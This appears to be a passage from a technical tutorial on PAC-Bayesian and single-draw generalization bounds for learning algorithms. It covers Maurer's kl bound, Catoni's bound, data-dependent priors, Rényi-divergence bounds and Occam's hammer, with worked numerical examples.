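It is the relative entropy between two coins with biases q and p. Maurer proved that, for any fixed hypothesis, any loss in [0, 1] and n ≥ 8,

E[exp(n kl(L_Z(w)‖L(w)))] ≤ 2√n.

Setting Δ = kl in the general theorem gives the bound in its current form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for every P,

kl(E_P[L_Z(W)] ‖ E_P[L(W)]) ≤ (D(P‖Q) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

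An older version has log(2n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. According to Maurer, with 10,000 examples, the new version gives the same bound as the older one but lowers the failure probability from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

To use the inequality, one looks for the largest p whose kl from the training loss does not exceed the right-hand side. Suppose the posterior has an average training loss of 0.05 and a relative entropy of 200 nats, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is

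(200 + log(200/0.05))/10,000 = 208.3/10,000 = 0.02083.

The function kl(0.05‖p) increases for p above 0.05, so a few trials are enough:

| p | kl(0.05‖p) |
|---|---|
| 0.1000 | 0.0167 |
| 0.1100 | 0.0226 |
| 0.1070 | 0.0207 |
| 0.1072 | 0.0209 |

The Gibbs predictor's population loss is therefore at most 0.107, with 95% confidence over the draw of the sample.

Many papers avoid the numerical step by loosening the inequality. Write q for the average training loss and b for the right-hand side. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², leads to q + √(b/2), which is 0.152 here. A sharper inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p > q, leads to

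q + b + √(2qb + b²),

which is 0.121. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit this form to Omar Rivasplata and coauthors. A formula by Niklas Thiemann and coauthors with a free parameter gives the same value at its best setting, and is easier to minimize over posteriors. Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin's version, q + √(2qb) + 2b, gives 0.137. (Alquier's tutorial prints it with 2n where n belongs. That would give 0.103, which is less than the exact inversion.)

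The choice matters most when the training loss is zero. Then kl(0‖p) = −log(1 − p), and exact inversion gives 1 − exp(−b) ≈ 0.021, compared with 0.102 from the Pinsker version. Apart from the logarithm and any growth in the relative entropy, the exact bound then shrinks as 1/n, while the Pinsker version still shrinks as 1/√n.

### Catoni's parametric bound

Catoni's bound has no √n in it. For a loss in [0, 1] and any λ > 0 chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every P satisfies

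E_P[L(W)] ≤ [1 − exp(−(λE_P[L_Z(W)] + D(P‖Q) + log(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)].

It comes from the general theorem with

Δ(q, p) = −log(1 − p(1 − e^(−λ/n))) − λq/n.

For the 0-1 loss, the first term cancels the exponential moment of the number of errors, so E[exp(nΔ(L_Z(w), L(w)))] = 1 for every hypothesis. For other losses in [0, 1], this expectation is at most 1. The logarithm of E[M(Z)] is therefore at most 0 and can be dropped from the bound.

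The parameter still has to suit the data. In the example above, λ = 8,000 gives a bound of 0.106, slightly better than the Maurer-Langford-Seeger bound. Half or twice that value gives 0.120, and λ = 2,000 gives 0.165. The same Gibbs posterior as before minimizes Catoni's bound for fixed λ.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that Catoni's bound holds for all λ at once if we replace log(1/δ) with log(2√n/δ), and that minimizing this new bound over λ recovers the Maurer-Langford-Seeger bound. We can then alternate between updating λ and updating the posterior, with no further correction.

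### Whether the log √n term is necessary

For a single hypothesis w chosen in advance, we can use the best λ without loosening the bound, because by Catoni's argument this λ depends on L(w), which is unknown but not random. When the posterior is chosen after seeing the data, the best λ varies with the sample, and the bound includes the 2√n so that it holds for every value this λ could take.

Maurer's calculation shows where the square root comes from. For the 0-1 loss, the expectation of exp(n kl(L_Z(w)‖L(w))) does not depend on L(w), as long as L(w) is neither 0 nor 1. It equals

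Σₖ (n choose k)(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n.

Term k is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. Most of these probabilities are of order 1/√n, and there are n + 1 of them, so the sum is of order √n. It is close to √(πn/2), which is about 125 for n = 10,000, compared with 200 for Maurer's simpler upper bound. Using the exact sum would reduce the logarithmic term by less than half a nat.

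*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) points out that dropping the term altogether gives exactly the formula obtained by minimizing Catoni's bound over its parameter after seeing the data, which invalidates the guarantee. The grids described earlier give a valid bound that is slightly looser than this formula.

A valid bound without the log(2√n) term exists in two cases. If the posterior equals the prior, the data played no part in choosing it, and the test-set bound kl ≤ log(1/δ)/n applies. If the posterior puts all its mass on one hypothesis in a countable class, the weighted union bound gives the Occam's razor bound, (log(1/Q(w)) + log(1/δ))/n. Langford asked in 2002 whether one theorem could cover these cases and everything between them without the extra term, and the question is still open.

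Maurer showed that the usual proof cannot remove this term. For a posterior weighted by exp(n kl(L_Z(w)‖L(w))), the steps before Markov's inequality are nearly tight, and the expectation is still at least √n. Removing the term would therefore take "a completely different path".

Guan and colleagues took such an approach in 2025, replacing relative entropy with Rényi and other divergences. For a uniform prior on a finite class, their bound has no log(2√n) term and recovers the Occam's razor bound in a limit. But it covers one hypothesis at a time, as the union bound already does, and for a nonuniform prior it depends on the smallest prior probability. The question remains open for spread-out posteriors.

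The term matters more when n is small. In the example with n = 10,000, removing it would lower the bound only from 0.107 to 0.106. With n = 100, a relative entropy of 5 and the same training loss and δ, removing it would lower the bound from 0.217 to 0.185. Some bounds avoid the term by multiplying the relative entropy by a constant above 1. Maurer notes that this is a disadvantage when the relative entropy grows faster than log n. At a relative entropy of 200 nats, a factor of 1.03 adds 6 nats, which is more than the 5.3 nats removed with the term.

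### Where the prior may come from

The prior is the user's main means of reducing the relative entropy. For a model with d parameters, a common choice is a Gaussian prior with center w₀ and standard deviation σ in every direction, and a Gaussian posterior with center m and standard deviation s. Then

D(P‖Q) = |m − w₀|²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²)].

The first term measures how far training moved the parameters from the prior's center. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, whose 2017 work gave the first nonvacuous PAC-Bayesian bounds for deep networks, found that zero was a poor center and used the network's random initialization instead. This is valid because the initialization does not depend on the data. They chose σ after seeing the data, which required a union bound over a grid of values and made the guarantee looser.

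Seeger proposed splitting the sample in two, training the prior on one part and evaluating the bound on the other. Conditional on the first part, the prior is fixed and the remaining examples are still independent, so the proof still holds. The posterior may use all the data, but the training loss in the bound must be computed on the second part alone, and n must count only those examples.

Suppose half of the 10,000 examples in the running example are used to choose the prior, and this reduces the relative entropy from 200 to 20 while the training loss stays at 0.05. The bound falls from 0.107 to 0.076. Because only half as many examples are left for evaluation, the split lowers the bound only if the relative entropy drops below about 96. Alquier reports that María Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors used priors of this kind to obtain a bound of 0.0279 for networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten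 digits. Dziugaite and Roy had earlier obtained 0.16 to 0.22 on MNIST. Part of the improvement came from other changes in training and in the bound.

If the prior depends on the evaluation data, the proof fails at the step that averages over the sample with the hypothesis held fixed. For example, a memorizer of 100 distinct points out of a million has training loss 0 and population loss 0.9999. If it is trained first and the prior is then chosen to put all its mass on it, the relative entropy is 0 and the Maurer-Langford-Seeger formula at δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.058. The proof requires the expectation of M(Z) to be at most 20, but with this prior M(Z) is 10⁴⁰⁰.

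Catoni's localization is one of two methods that allow a more limited dependence on the evaluation data. It starts from a prior with density proportional to exp(−βL(w)) relative to Q. This prior favors hypotheses with low population loss, and the theorem allows it because it doesn't depend on the sample. Nobody can compute this prior, but Catoni bounds the relative entropy from it by the relative entropy from a version based on the training loss, plus correction terms. In 2021, Alquier knew of no application of localization to neural networks.

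Dziugaite and Roy instead require the prior to be differentially private, which means that replacing any one example may change the probability that the chosen prior lies in any given set by a factor of at most e^η. The right-hand side of the kl bound then gains the term η²/2 + η√(log(4/δ)/(2n)), and the 2√n inside the logarithm becomes 4√n. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the added term is about 0.0065, which is as much as 65 more nats of relative entropy would add.

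### What the relative entropy cannot handle

The infinite bound mentioned earlier for deterministic learners on continuous classes also applies to learners that generalize well. For example, suppose that one of the rules "rain if the pressure is below c" is always right, and that the rescaled pressures and the prior on c are both uniform between 0 and 1. A learner that returns the midpoint of the values of c that give no training errors has an infinite bound, although the class has VC dimension 1.

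Choosing the hypothesis with a little randomness fixes this. Catoni suggests drawing it from the prior restricted to hypotheses that label the whole training sample the same way as the trained one. The relative entropy is then the logarithm of 1 over the prior probability of that set. With 1,000 examples, the thresholds without training errors typically form an interval of length about 0.0015, which gives a relative entropy of 6.5 nats and a bound of 0.014 at δ = 0.05. The bound applies to a rule that draws a new threshold from the interval at each use. Catoni expects this rule to agree with the original one on most new inputs.

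The repair works here because the prior matches the data. If all the pressures fell into a range to which the prior gives probability one in a million, the relative entropy would rise by 13.8 nats and the bound would rise to 0.027. The PAC-Bayesian bound would grow without limit as the range narrowed further, while the VC bound would not change.

With d parameters and s small compared with σ, halving s increases the Gaussian relative entropy by almost d log 2, or about 690,000 nats for a million parameters. A useful bound therefore needs a solution at which large perturbations barely raise the training loss. Alquier mentions stochastic gradient descent's tendency to find such flat minima as one reason the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy were not vacuous. Another approach is to round the parameters to a discrete set, on which a prior can give a single hypothesis positive probability.

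Even when the bound is small, the posterior can include some bad hypotheses. If the posterior average of the population loss is 0.107, then by Markov's inequality, up to 21% of the posterior can have a population loss of 0.5 or more. As with learner B, we may not be able to tell which hypotheses these are from their training losses.

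## Single-draw bounds: a guarantee for one drawn hypothesis

A single-draw bound applies to one hypothesis drawn from the posterior, rather than to the posterior average. If many teams each collect a sample and train once, at δ = 0.05 about 95% or more of them get a hypothesis that satisfies its bound.

Single-draw bounds match the usual practice with neural networks, where people train once and keep using the saved parameters. Catoni proved a single-draw bound in 2007, and *Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) proved a similar one by a different method.

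### From a fixed hypothesis to a drawn one

Alquier gives a short proof of the basic bound. Take a loss in [0, 1], and choose the learner, the prior Q and a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. Write

r(W, Z) = log [dP(W|Z)/dQ](W)

for the log ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn hypothesis. It is positive if the learner favors W more on this sample than the prior does, and negative if it favors W less. With probability at least 1 − δ over the pair (W, Z),

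L(W) ≤ L_Z(W) + λ/(8n) + (r(W, Z) + log(1/δ))/λ.

This bound replaces the unknown marginal in the earlier information-density bound with a known prior Q. As in the earlier proof, we average the exponential inequality for a fixed hypothesis over draws from Q, change the measure from Q to the learner's posterior, and apply Markov's inequality.

Catoni points out a striking case. If the learner draws from the Gibbs posterior with the same λ, then

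L_Z(W) + r(W, Z)/λ = −(1/λ) log E_Q[exp(−λL_Z(W′))].

The right-hand side does not contain W, so every draw from the same sample has the same bound. In the example with 1,000 fair coins, 100 days and λ = 40, a drawn coin with a training loss of 0.34 has a log ratio of 4.4, and a coin with a training loss of 0.46 has a log ratio of −0.4. For both coins, the training loss plus the log ratio divided by λ is 0.45, and the bound at δ = 0.1 is 0.56. The PAC-Bayesian bound for this posterior was also 0.56, so here keeping a single coin gives the same bound as redrawing one for every forecast.

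### Two general theorems

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, replace λ(L(W) − L_Z(W)) with any function f of the sample and the hypothesis. Let ξ be the expectation of exp(f(Z, W′)) when W′ comes from the prior. The same change of measure and Markov's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ over the pair,

f(Z, W) ≤ r(W, Z) + log(ξ/δ).

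Their PAC-Bayesian counterpart has the same ξ but averages f over the posterior and replaces r with the relative entropy. Turning it into a statement about the average losses also requires f to be convex in the two losses. The single-draw version doesn't need convexity because it contains no average.

For f = n kl(L_Z(W)‖L(W)), Maurer's limit ξ ≤ 2√n leads to

kl(L_Z(W)‖L(W)) ≤ (r(W, Z) + log(2√n/δ))/n,

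the single-draw version of the Maurer-Langford-Seeger bound. An earlier example used a learner that draws a threshold uniformly from those without training errors. Its log ratio was 6.5 for every threshold in the interval, so the bound of 0.014 also holds for one threshold that someone draws once and keeps.

The theorem even allows a prior that depends on the sample. The difficulty then lies in bounding ξ, since one can no longer average over the sample with the hypothesis held fixed. Rivasplata and colleagues manage this for a prior with density proportional to exp(−γL_Z(w)) relative to a fixed distribution. They take f = √n(L(W) − L_Z(W)) and show that

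log ξ ≤ 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + log(1 + √e).

If the learner draws from this same distribution, the log ratio is zero on every draw. For n = 10,000, γ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the generalization gap is then at most 0.10.

Blanchard and Fleuret's theorem, Occam's hammer, extends any bound for a hypothesis chosen in advance to a drawn hypothesis by adjusting the failure probability. It uses no exponential moments. Let θ = exp(r) be the density ratio at the drawn hypothesis. Let U be a positive random variable whose distribution is chosen in advance, and let B(x) = E[U·1{U ≤ x}]. If one applies the original bound at failure probability min(δB(1/θ), 1), the drawn hypothesis violates it with probability at most δ.

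To see why, we can write the failure probability as an average over the prior in which each hypothesis has weight θ, and θ as the integral of 1/y² over all y ≥ 1/θ. For these y, a failure at level δB(1/θ) is also a failure at the less strict level δB(y). For any fixed hypothesis, a failure at level δB(y) has probability at most δB(y). The failure probability is therefore at most the integral of δB(y)/y² over all positive y, which equals δE[U · (1/U)] = δ.

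For classification, Blanchard and Fleuret choose U so that, whenever the population loss exceeds the training loss,

kl(L_Z(W)‖L(W)) ≤ log(n/δ)/n + max(r(W, Z), 0)/(n − 1).

They were unsure at the time whether the PAC-Bayesian technique was precise enough to give a pointwise bound of this kind. The bound from Rivasplata and colleagues' theorem is tighter, by about 3.9 nats for n = 10,000. But the hammer can also start from other bounds, such as the exact binomial bound for a fixed hypothesis. If the learner always draws uniformly from a set with the same prior probability, U can be that constant, and the numerator is then r + log(1/δ), with no term in n.

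### The Gaussian case

For a neural network, take the Gaussian prior and posterior described earlier, with centers w₀ and m, and give both the same standard deviation σ. The center m is the result of ordinary training, and the drawn hypothesis is W = m + σG, where G is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. The relative entropy is K = |m − w₀|²/(2σ²), and the log ratio is

r = (|W − w₀|² − |W − m|²)/(2σ²) = K + (m − w₀)·G/σ.

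The last term is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |m − w₀|/σ = √(2K). The log ratio therefore has mean K and standard deviation √(2K), whatever the number of parameters. For K = 50, the log ratio is 50 ± 10. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) sampled 400 networks in each of several settings. Two of the log ratios they report are 46 ± 10 and 207 ± 21, close to what the formula predicts.

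The table shows how this affects the bound for K = 50 and δ = 0.05, assuming every drawn network has a training loss of 0.05.

| Log ratio of the draw | Bound, n = 1,000 | Bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.145 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 0.158 | 0.077 |
| 60 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| 70 | 0.182 | 0.082 |

A typical draw has the same bound as the posterior average, and about two thirds of draws fall between the rows for 40 and 60. The relative variation, √(2K)/K = √(2/K), shrinks as K grows. At K = 2, the log ratio has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and it is negative on about 16% of draws.

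A low log ratio is weak evidence that a particular network is good. For K = 50 the two centers are 10σ apart, and a log ratio of 30 only means that the noise moved the parameters 2σ back toward w₀. Log ratios of 30 or less occur on 2.3% of draws. The theorem allows the bound to fail on 5% of draws, so the theorem would still hold if the bound failed on all of these. Someone who redraws the noise until the log ratio is low has no guarantee at the stated δ.

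We can instead compute one bound that doesn't depend on the draw. The log ratio exceeds K + 1.96√(2K) with probability 0.025. Using this threshold in place of r, and the other 0.025 as the failure probability of the bound, gives 0.082 for K = 50 and n = 10,000.

### Replacing the log ratio with a Rényi divergence

Viallard and colleagues remove the dependence on the draw in another way, which also works for posteriors that are not Gaussian. They use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

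D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α],

which approaches the relative entropy as α falls to 1 and never decreases as α grows. Let φ be a positive function of the sample and hypothesis. The proof goes as follows:

1. For a given sample, Markov's inequality shows that φ(W, Z) is at most 2/δ times its posterior average, except with probability δ/2.
2. Hölder's inequality limits this posterior average by a product of two prior averages, one of (dP/dQ)^α and one of φ^(α/(α−1)), each raised to a power. The first becomes the Rényi divergence.
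3. A second use of Markov's inequality, now over samples, replaces the other prior average with its expectation, except with probability δ/2.

For α = 2 and the kl measure of the gap, the result is

kl(L_Z(W)‖L(W)) ≤ (D₂(P(W|Z)‖Q) + log(16√n/δ³))/n.

The order-2 Rényi bound is larger than the log-ratio bound for a typical draw for two reasons. First, for Gaussians with equal variance, D₂ = 2K, which is twice the average log ratio. Second, the confidence term grows from log(2√n/δ) to log(16√n/δ³), an increase of about 8 nats at δ = 0.05. In the example with K = 50 and n = 10,000, the Rényi bound is 0.090, compared with 0.077 for the log-ratio bound at a typical draw. An order α of about 1.27 would lower the Rényi bound to 0.085, but the theorem requires choosing α in advance, and the best α depends on K and hence on the data. The Gaussian quantile used above gives 0.082, and at δ = 0.05 it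 gives a smaller bound than the order-2 Rényi bound for every K and n.

Viallard and colleagues accept the looser formula because they want to train a network by minimizing the bound, and the log ratio r is a poor training objective because its gradient is noisy. The gradient of r with respect to m is (m − w₀)/σ² + G/σ. The first term has length √(2K)/σ, and the second, which is noise, has length about √d/σ for d parameters. With K = 50 and a million parameters, the noise in each gradient is about 100 times as long as the signal, although the value of r varies by only 20%. The gradient of the Rényi divergence has no noise term.

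For a fixed λ, averaging the single-draw bound over the posterior replaces the Gaussian log ratio with K and gives exactly the PAC-Bayesian bound. So a user can also train m on the PAC-Bayesian objective, draw one network, and compute the log-ratio bound only for that network.

### What the learner has to satisfy

The bound is stated for one learner fixed in advance, but that learner can be any rule for turning a sample into a posterior, including "fit fifty Gaussians, keep the one with the best objective, and draw from it". Rivasplata and colleagues note that one such rule can describe a whole family of distributions with parameters learned from data. The rule doesn't have to be written down beforehand, as long as the prior was. The bound depends on the rule only through the posterior for the observed sample, so Maurer's argument about the least favorable posterior applies here too.

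The user has to choose a posterior before looking at any draw from it. A PAC-Bayesian bound holds for all fifty Gaussians simultaneously with no extra term, but for single-draw guarantees on one network from each to hold together, the user has to add log 50 ≈ 3.9 to the numerator.

The log ratio also has to exist, which requires the posterior to have a density relative to the prior. Without one, the usual single-draw theorem does not apply, while a PAC-Bayesian theorem remains formally true with an infinite relative entropy. The proof by Rivasplata and colleagues strictly also requires the prior to have a density relative to the posterior. The threshold learner violates this second condition, but an upper bound does not need it, as with the information density.

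The single-draw bound does have an advantage, though, when the learner might return a hypothesis at which the prior has no density. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that relative entropy and similar divergences then give vacuous guarantees, however rarely the learner returns such a hypothesis. Suppose a program that should add Gaussian noise to the trained parameters skips this step on one run in a thousand. The relative entropy is then infinite on every sample. If we set the log ratio to infinity for the runs without noise, the single-draw proof still works, and the other 999 runs keep a finite, almost unchanged bound. For a PAC-Bayesian bound, we would first have to separate out the faulty runs and add 0.001 to the average loss.

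### When one draw becomes several

Anyone who draws k hypotheses and keeps the best needs a bound that holds for all k of them at once. The union bound gives this by adding log k to the numerator. One can also treat the whole procedure as a single learner. The kept hypothesis is at most k times as likely to lie in a given set as a single draw is, so the log ratio rises by at most log k.

The correction raises the bound only slightly. In the Gaussian example with n = 10,000 and a log ratio of 50, keeping the best of 20 draws raises the bound from 0.077 to 0.078, and keeping the best of 1,000 raises it to 0.079. Viallard and colleagues similarly add a log T term to choose among T priors, one from each pass of training on a separate set of examples.

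Without the correction, the bound can fail for the selected hypothesis with probability far above δ. Suppose one label in ten in learner B's data is flipped to 1, and its memorizer reproduces the labels in the sample and predicts 1 everywhere else. A single run still returns the memorizer with probability 0.01, so a guarantee at δ = 0.01 need not cover it. But the memorizer has a training loss of about 0, while the always-0 hypothesis errs on the flipped labels. Someone who runs 100 seeds and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest training loss therefore gets the memorizer, whose population loss is about 0.9, with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

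In the Gaussian case, only the final noise has to be random, so only noise seeds count toward k. Trying several of them and keeping the best network adds log k. The seeds for initialization and data order only affect the center m, so a user can train with many of them, pick the center with the lowest training loss, and draw the noise once without adding log k. The choice of center affects the bound only through K and the training loss of the drawn network.

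At the other extreme, fixing the noise seed as well makes the learner deterministic, so the log ratio from a continuous prior is infinite. A prior over only the values a computer can store makes the ratio finite but hardly helps. A million 16-bit parameters have 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and a uniform prior over them gives a log ratio of about 11 million nats.

### Bounds that need no draw

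The last calculation is a case of the Occam bound, the weighted union bound whose complexity term is log(1/Q(w)). With high probability over the sample, it holds for every hypothesis at once, so the user can inspect every hypothesis, try any number of seeds and choose by any criterion, without adding log k or knowing the learner's distribution. Blanchard and Fleuret extend the result to arbitrary bounds for a fixed hypothesis and recover it as a special case of Occam's hammer. The Occam bound is useful only where the prior gives single hypotheses positive probability.

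On a countable class, we can compare this directly with the single-draw bound, because

r(w, Z) = log(1/Q(w)) − log(1/P(w|Z)).

The single-draw complexity term is smaller than the Occam term by log(1/P(w|Z)), which is large when the learner spreads its probability over many hypotheses and zero when it is deterministic. For the learner that picks uniformly among the best 100 of 1,000 coins over 100 days, the Occam term is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for every coin, and the log ratio is log 10 ≈ 2.3 for each coin the learner can pick. Because the log ratio is constant, the numerator contains no term in n. At δ = 0.1, the Occam bound allows a gap of 0.21 for all the coins at once, and the single-draw bound allows 0.15 for the coin drawn. Someone who looks through the 100 candidates and takes the best one has to add log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log ratio, which raises it to 6.9 and the bound to 0.21.

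## When the dependence on δ counts as high probability

Under the convention that Hellström and Durisi give, a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ counts as a high-probability bound only if it grows at most logarithmically in 1/δ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply the same rule to PAC-Bayesian bounds. Many authors use the phrase for any bound with a stated confidence, so one has to check the formula. Most bounds take a square root, so a high-probability bound usually depends on δ through √(log(1/δ)) rather than √(1/δ).

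### Why the line falls at the logarithm

Union bounds over many events are practical when the dependence on δ is logarithmic. Suppose we estimate the population loss of one fixed hypothesis to within ε = 0.1, for a loss in [0, 1] and δ = 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, requires 1/(4ε²δ) = 500 examples. The exponential inequality behind the test-set bound requires log(2/δ)/(2ε²), or about 185. To cover 1,000 hypotheses at once, a union bound gives each a failure probability of 0.00005. Chebyshev's inequality then requires 500,000 examples and the exponential inequality about 530. In general, a union bound over k events multiplies the sample size from Chebyshev's inequality by k, but only adds log k to the log(2/δ) in the exponential one. The finite-class bound, the grids for λ and the correction for keeping the best of k draws all rely on this logarithmic dependence.

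Some users also need a very small δ for its own sake. A company that trains 1,000 models a year and certifies each at δ = 0.05 could issue as many as 50 false certificates a year on average, compared with one every thousand years at δ = 10⁻⁶.

In their 2020 conference paper, Hellström and Durisi compare two single-draw bounds that differ sharply in this respect. One contains the mutual information I(W; Z). The other contains the maximal leakage ℒ, a larger measure of dependence defined further on. To guarantee |gen(W, Z)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have either

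n ≥ (2σ²/ε²) [(I(W; Z) + h(δ))/δ + log 2]

or

n ≥ (2σ²/ε²) [ℒ + log(2/δ)],

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) is the entropy of a coin with bias δ. The table gives the number of examples for ε = 0.1, σ = 1/2 and an information term of 10 nats in both formulas. The middle column is the level each of 1,000 guarantees needs if they are to hold together with probability 0.95.

| Information term | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.00005 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
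|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal leakage | 680 | 1,030 | 1,230 |
| Mutual information | 10,200 | 10 million | 500 million |

### When the information term is random

The data-dependent PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds contain δ only inside a logarithm, so by convention they count as high-probability bounds. But their information term depends on the sample or the drawn hypothesis, and it may be very large in rare cases. For learner A, the relative entropy is 0.01 on most samples and 1,018 on the 1% that it memorizes.

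This causes no trouble for someone who has the sample and can compute the term. Someone planning how much data to collect needs a constant instead, and the obvious candidate is the mean. The relative entropy D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) has mean I(W; Z), so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2I(W; Z)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Spending the other half of δ on the PAC-Bayesian bound itself gives

E[gen(W, Z) | Z] ≤ √((2σ²/n)(2I(W; Z)/δ + log(2/δ))).

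This bound again contains the factor 1/δ. For learner A with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 1.4 on every sample, while the data-dependent bound was 0.16 on 99% of samples.

### Why mutual information alone cannot give a logarithm

One might suspect that a better proof would remove the 1/δ. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, showed that none can. Their main theorem concerns the 0-1 loss and a learner whose hypothesis has at most d bits of mutual information with the sample:

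P(|gen(W, Z)| > ε) < (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1).

They give four proofs and a shorter sketch for deterministic learners. For such a learner, the mutual information equals the entropy of the output, which is the mean of log₂(1/P(w)). By Markov's inequality, this logarithm is at most d/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. At most 2^(d/δ) hypotheses have probability at least 2^(−d/δ), and a union bound over them adds d/δ bits. The 1/δ therefore comes from the number of hypotheses the learner might return outside a set of bad samples.

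For randomized learners, let p be the probability of a large gap when W comes from training on Z, and q the probability when W and Z are independent. Relative entropy cannot increase when the pair (W, Z) is replaced by the answer to whether the gap is large, so kl(p‖q) ≤ I(W; Z). Since kl(p‖q) is at least p log(1/q) − log 2, and q is at most 2exp(−2nε²), solving for p gives a bound of the stated form. With 10 nats (14.4 bits) of information, the theorem as printed requires about 15,500 examples at δ = 0.05. The theorem measures information in bits but omits the factor log₂ e ≈ 1.44 that should then multiply 2nε². Restoring this factor reduces the number to 10,700, and also keeping h(p) in place of log 2, as Hellström and Durisi do, gives the 10,200 in the table.

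If the training error is always zero, Bassily and colleagues can replace ε² with ε, up to constants, but the dependence on δ remains. They contrast this with classes of finite VC dimension, where the required number of examples grows only with log(1/δ). The following learner shows that the difference is real.

1. The domain is a very large finite set. Examples are uniform draws from it, and every label is 1.
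2. About 4·2ⁿ/n subsets are fixed in advance, each containing half of the domain. A random choice of subsets works.
3. If one of these subsets contains the whole sample, the learner predicts 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere, taking the first such subset if there are several. Otherwise it predicts 1 everywhere.

The training error is always 0. Any one subset contains the whole sample with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, and Bassily and colleagues show that some subset does so with probability between 1/n and 4/n. When one does, the population loss is at least 1/2. Identifying a subset takes about n bits, but the learner does it with probability at most 4/n, so the mutual information is little more than 4 bits, however large n is.

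For n = 1,000, this learner has a gap of at least 0.5 on at least one sample in 1,000. If a bound of the form √((2σ²/n)(I(W; Z) + log(2/δ))) were valid, then at δ = 0.0005 the gap could exceed 0.07 on at most one sample in 2,000, which contradicts that failure rate. When the information is only a few bits, guaranteeing a gap below 1/2 with probability 1 − δ therefore takes at least 1/δ examples. The learner that Frey and colleagues used against block-sample bounds also fails rarely in this way.

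For this learner, the data-dependent bound is large only on the bad samples. On each of them, the relative entropy is at least n log 2 ≈ 693 nats, and the PAC-Bayesian bound at δ = 0.0005 rises to 0.59, compared with 0.07 on the other samples. The rare event that makes the average-information bound depend on 1/δ can therefore be detected from the sample.

### Boosting the confidence by changing the learner

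Bassily and colleagues also describe a standard way to recover log(1/δ) by running the learner several times. Suppose one run has population loss at most ε with probability 1/2. The procedure trains on k = ⌈log₂(2/δ)⌉ separate subsamples and keeps the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a fresh validation set. All k runs are bad with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/2, and a validation set of log(4k/δ)/(2ε²) examples estimates every loss to within ε, except with probability δ/2. The theorem states that the chosen hypothesis has loss at most ε, but the argument supports only 3ε, because validation can underestimate the loss of the chosen hypothesis and overestimate that of the best one, each by up to ε.

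Boosting still needs far fewer examples. For a learner with zero training loss and 10 nats of mutual information, the direct bound needs 500 million examples to guarantee a population loss of at most 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Boosting needs about 107,000 if we aim for a loss of 0.05 in each run and estimate that loss to within 0.025 on validation data. Each of the 21 runs needs about 4,400 examples, or 92,700 across all runs, and validation needs 14,600.

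This is consistent with the lower bound because the guarantee applies to a different learner. The boosted learner can have up to kd + log₂ k bits of mutual information with its data, and it trains each candidate on a small share of that data. The guarantee's logarithmic dependence on δ comes from independent repetition and a held-out set. The theorem gives no guarantee for a single model already trained on all the data.

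### Moments and tails of the information density

Between the mean and the full distribution of the information term lie its higher moments. Applying Markov's inequality to the t-th power of the relative entropy gives a PAC-Bayesian bound that grows as δ^(−1/t) inside the square root. Hellström and Durisi have a single-draw counterpart. With M_t for the t-th root of E[|ı(W, Z) − I(W; Z)|^t], it is

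gen(W, Z) ≤ √((2σ²/n)(I(W; Z) + M_t/(δ/2)^(1/t) + log(2/δ))).

The introduction to the journal paper gives the dependence as 1/δ^t, but the exponent in the theorem is 1/t. As t goes to infinity, the power of δ disappears and M_t becomes the largest possible deviation of the information density from its mean. If that deviation is finite, the bound is then a high-probability bound.

They have a further bound that uses the tail directly. Choose a threshold γ. For a pair with information density below γ, training makes the pair at most e^γ times as likely as independent drawing does. Counting all other pairs as failures gives, for any event E,

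P(E) ≤ e^γ P′(E) + P(ı(W, Z) ≥ γ),

where P′ is the probability under independent drawing. Taking E to be a gap larger than ε leads to

|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((2σ²/n)(γ + log(2/(δ − P(ı(W, Z) ≥ γ))))).

A high threshold enlarges the bound directly, and a low threshold uses up most of δ. The proof contains no λ, so the mistake in the 2020 papers does not affect it.

To see the effect of each step, suppose the earlier network with Gaussian noise has relative entropy K = 50 on every sample, so the log ratio has mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The table gives the number of examples needed for a gap of 0.1, with half of δ assigned to the log ratio.

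| What one uses about the log ratio | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| First absolute moment | 18,600 | 800 million |
| Second moment | 5,800 | 710,000 |
| Fourth moment | 4,300 | 28,000 |
| Eighth moment | 4,100 | 8,700 |
| Sixteenth moment | 4,200 | 6,300 |
| Gaussian tail | 3,700 | 5,700 |

M_t increases with t, so the highest moment does not always give the best bound. At δ = 0.05, the eighth moment gives a better bound than the sixteenth. Hellström and Durisi point out that, in general, the quality of the bound depends on how well one can control these moments, which usually requires knowing a lot about the learner and the data.

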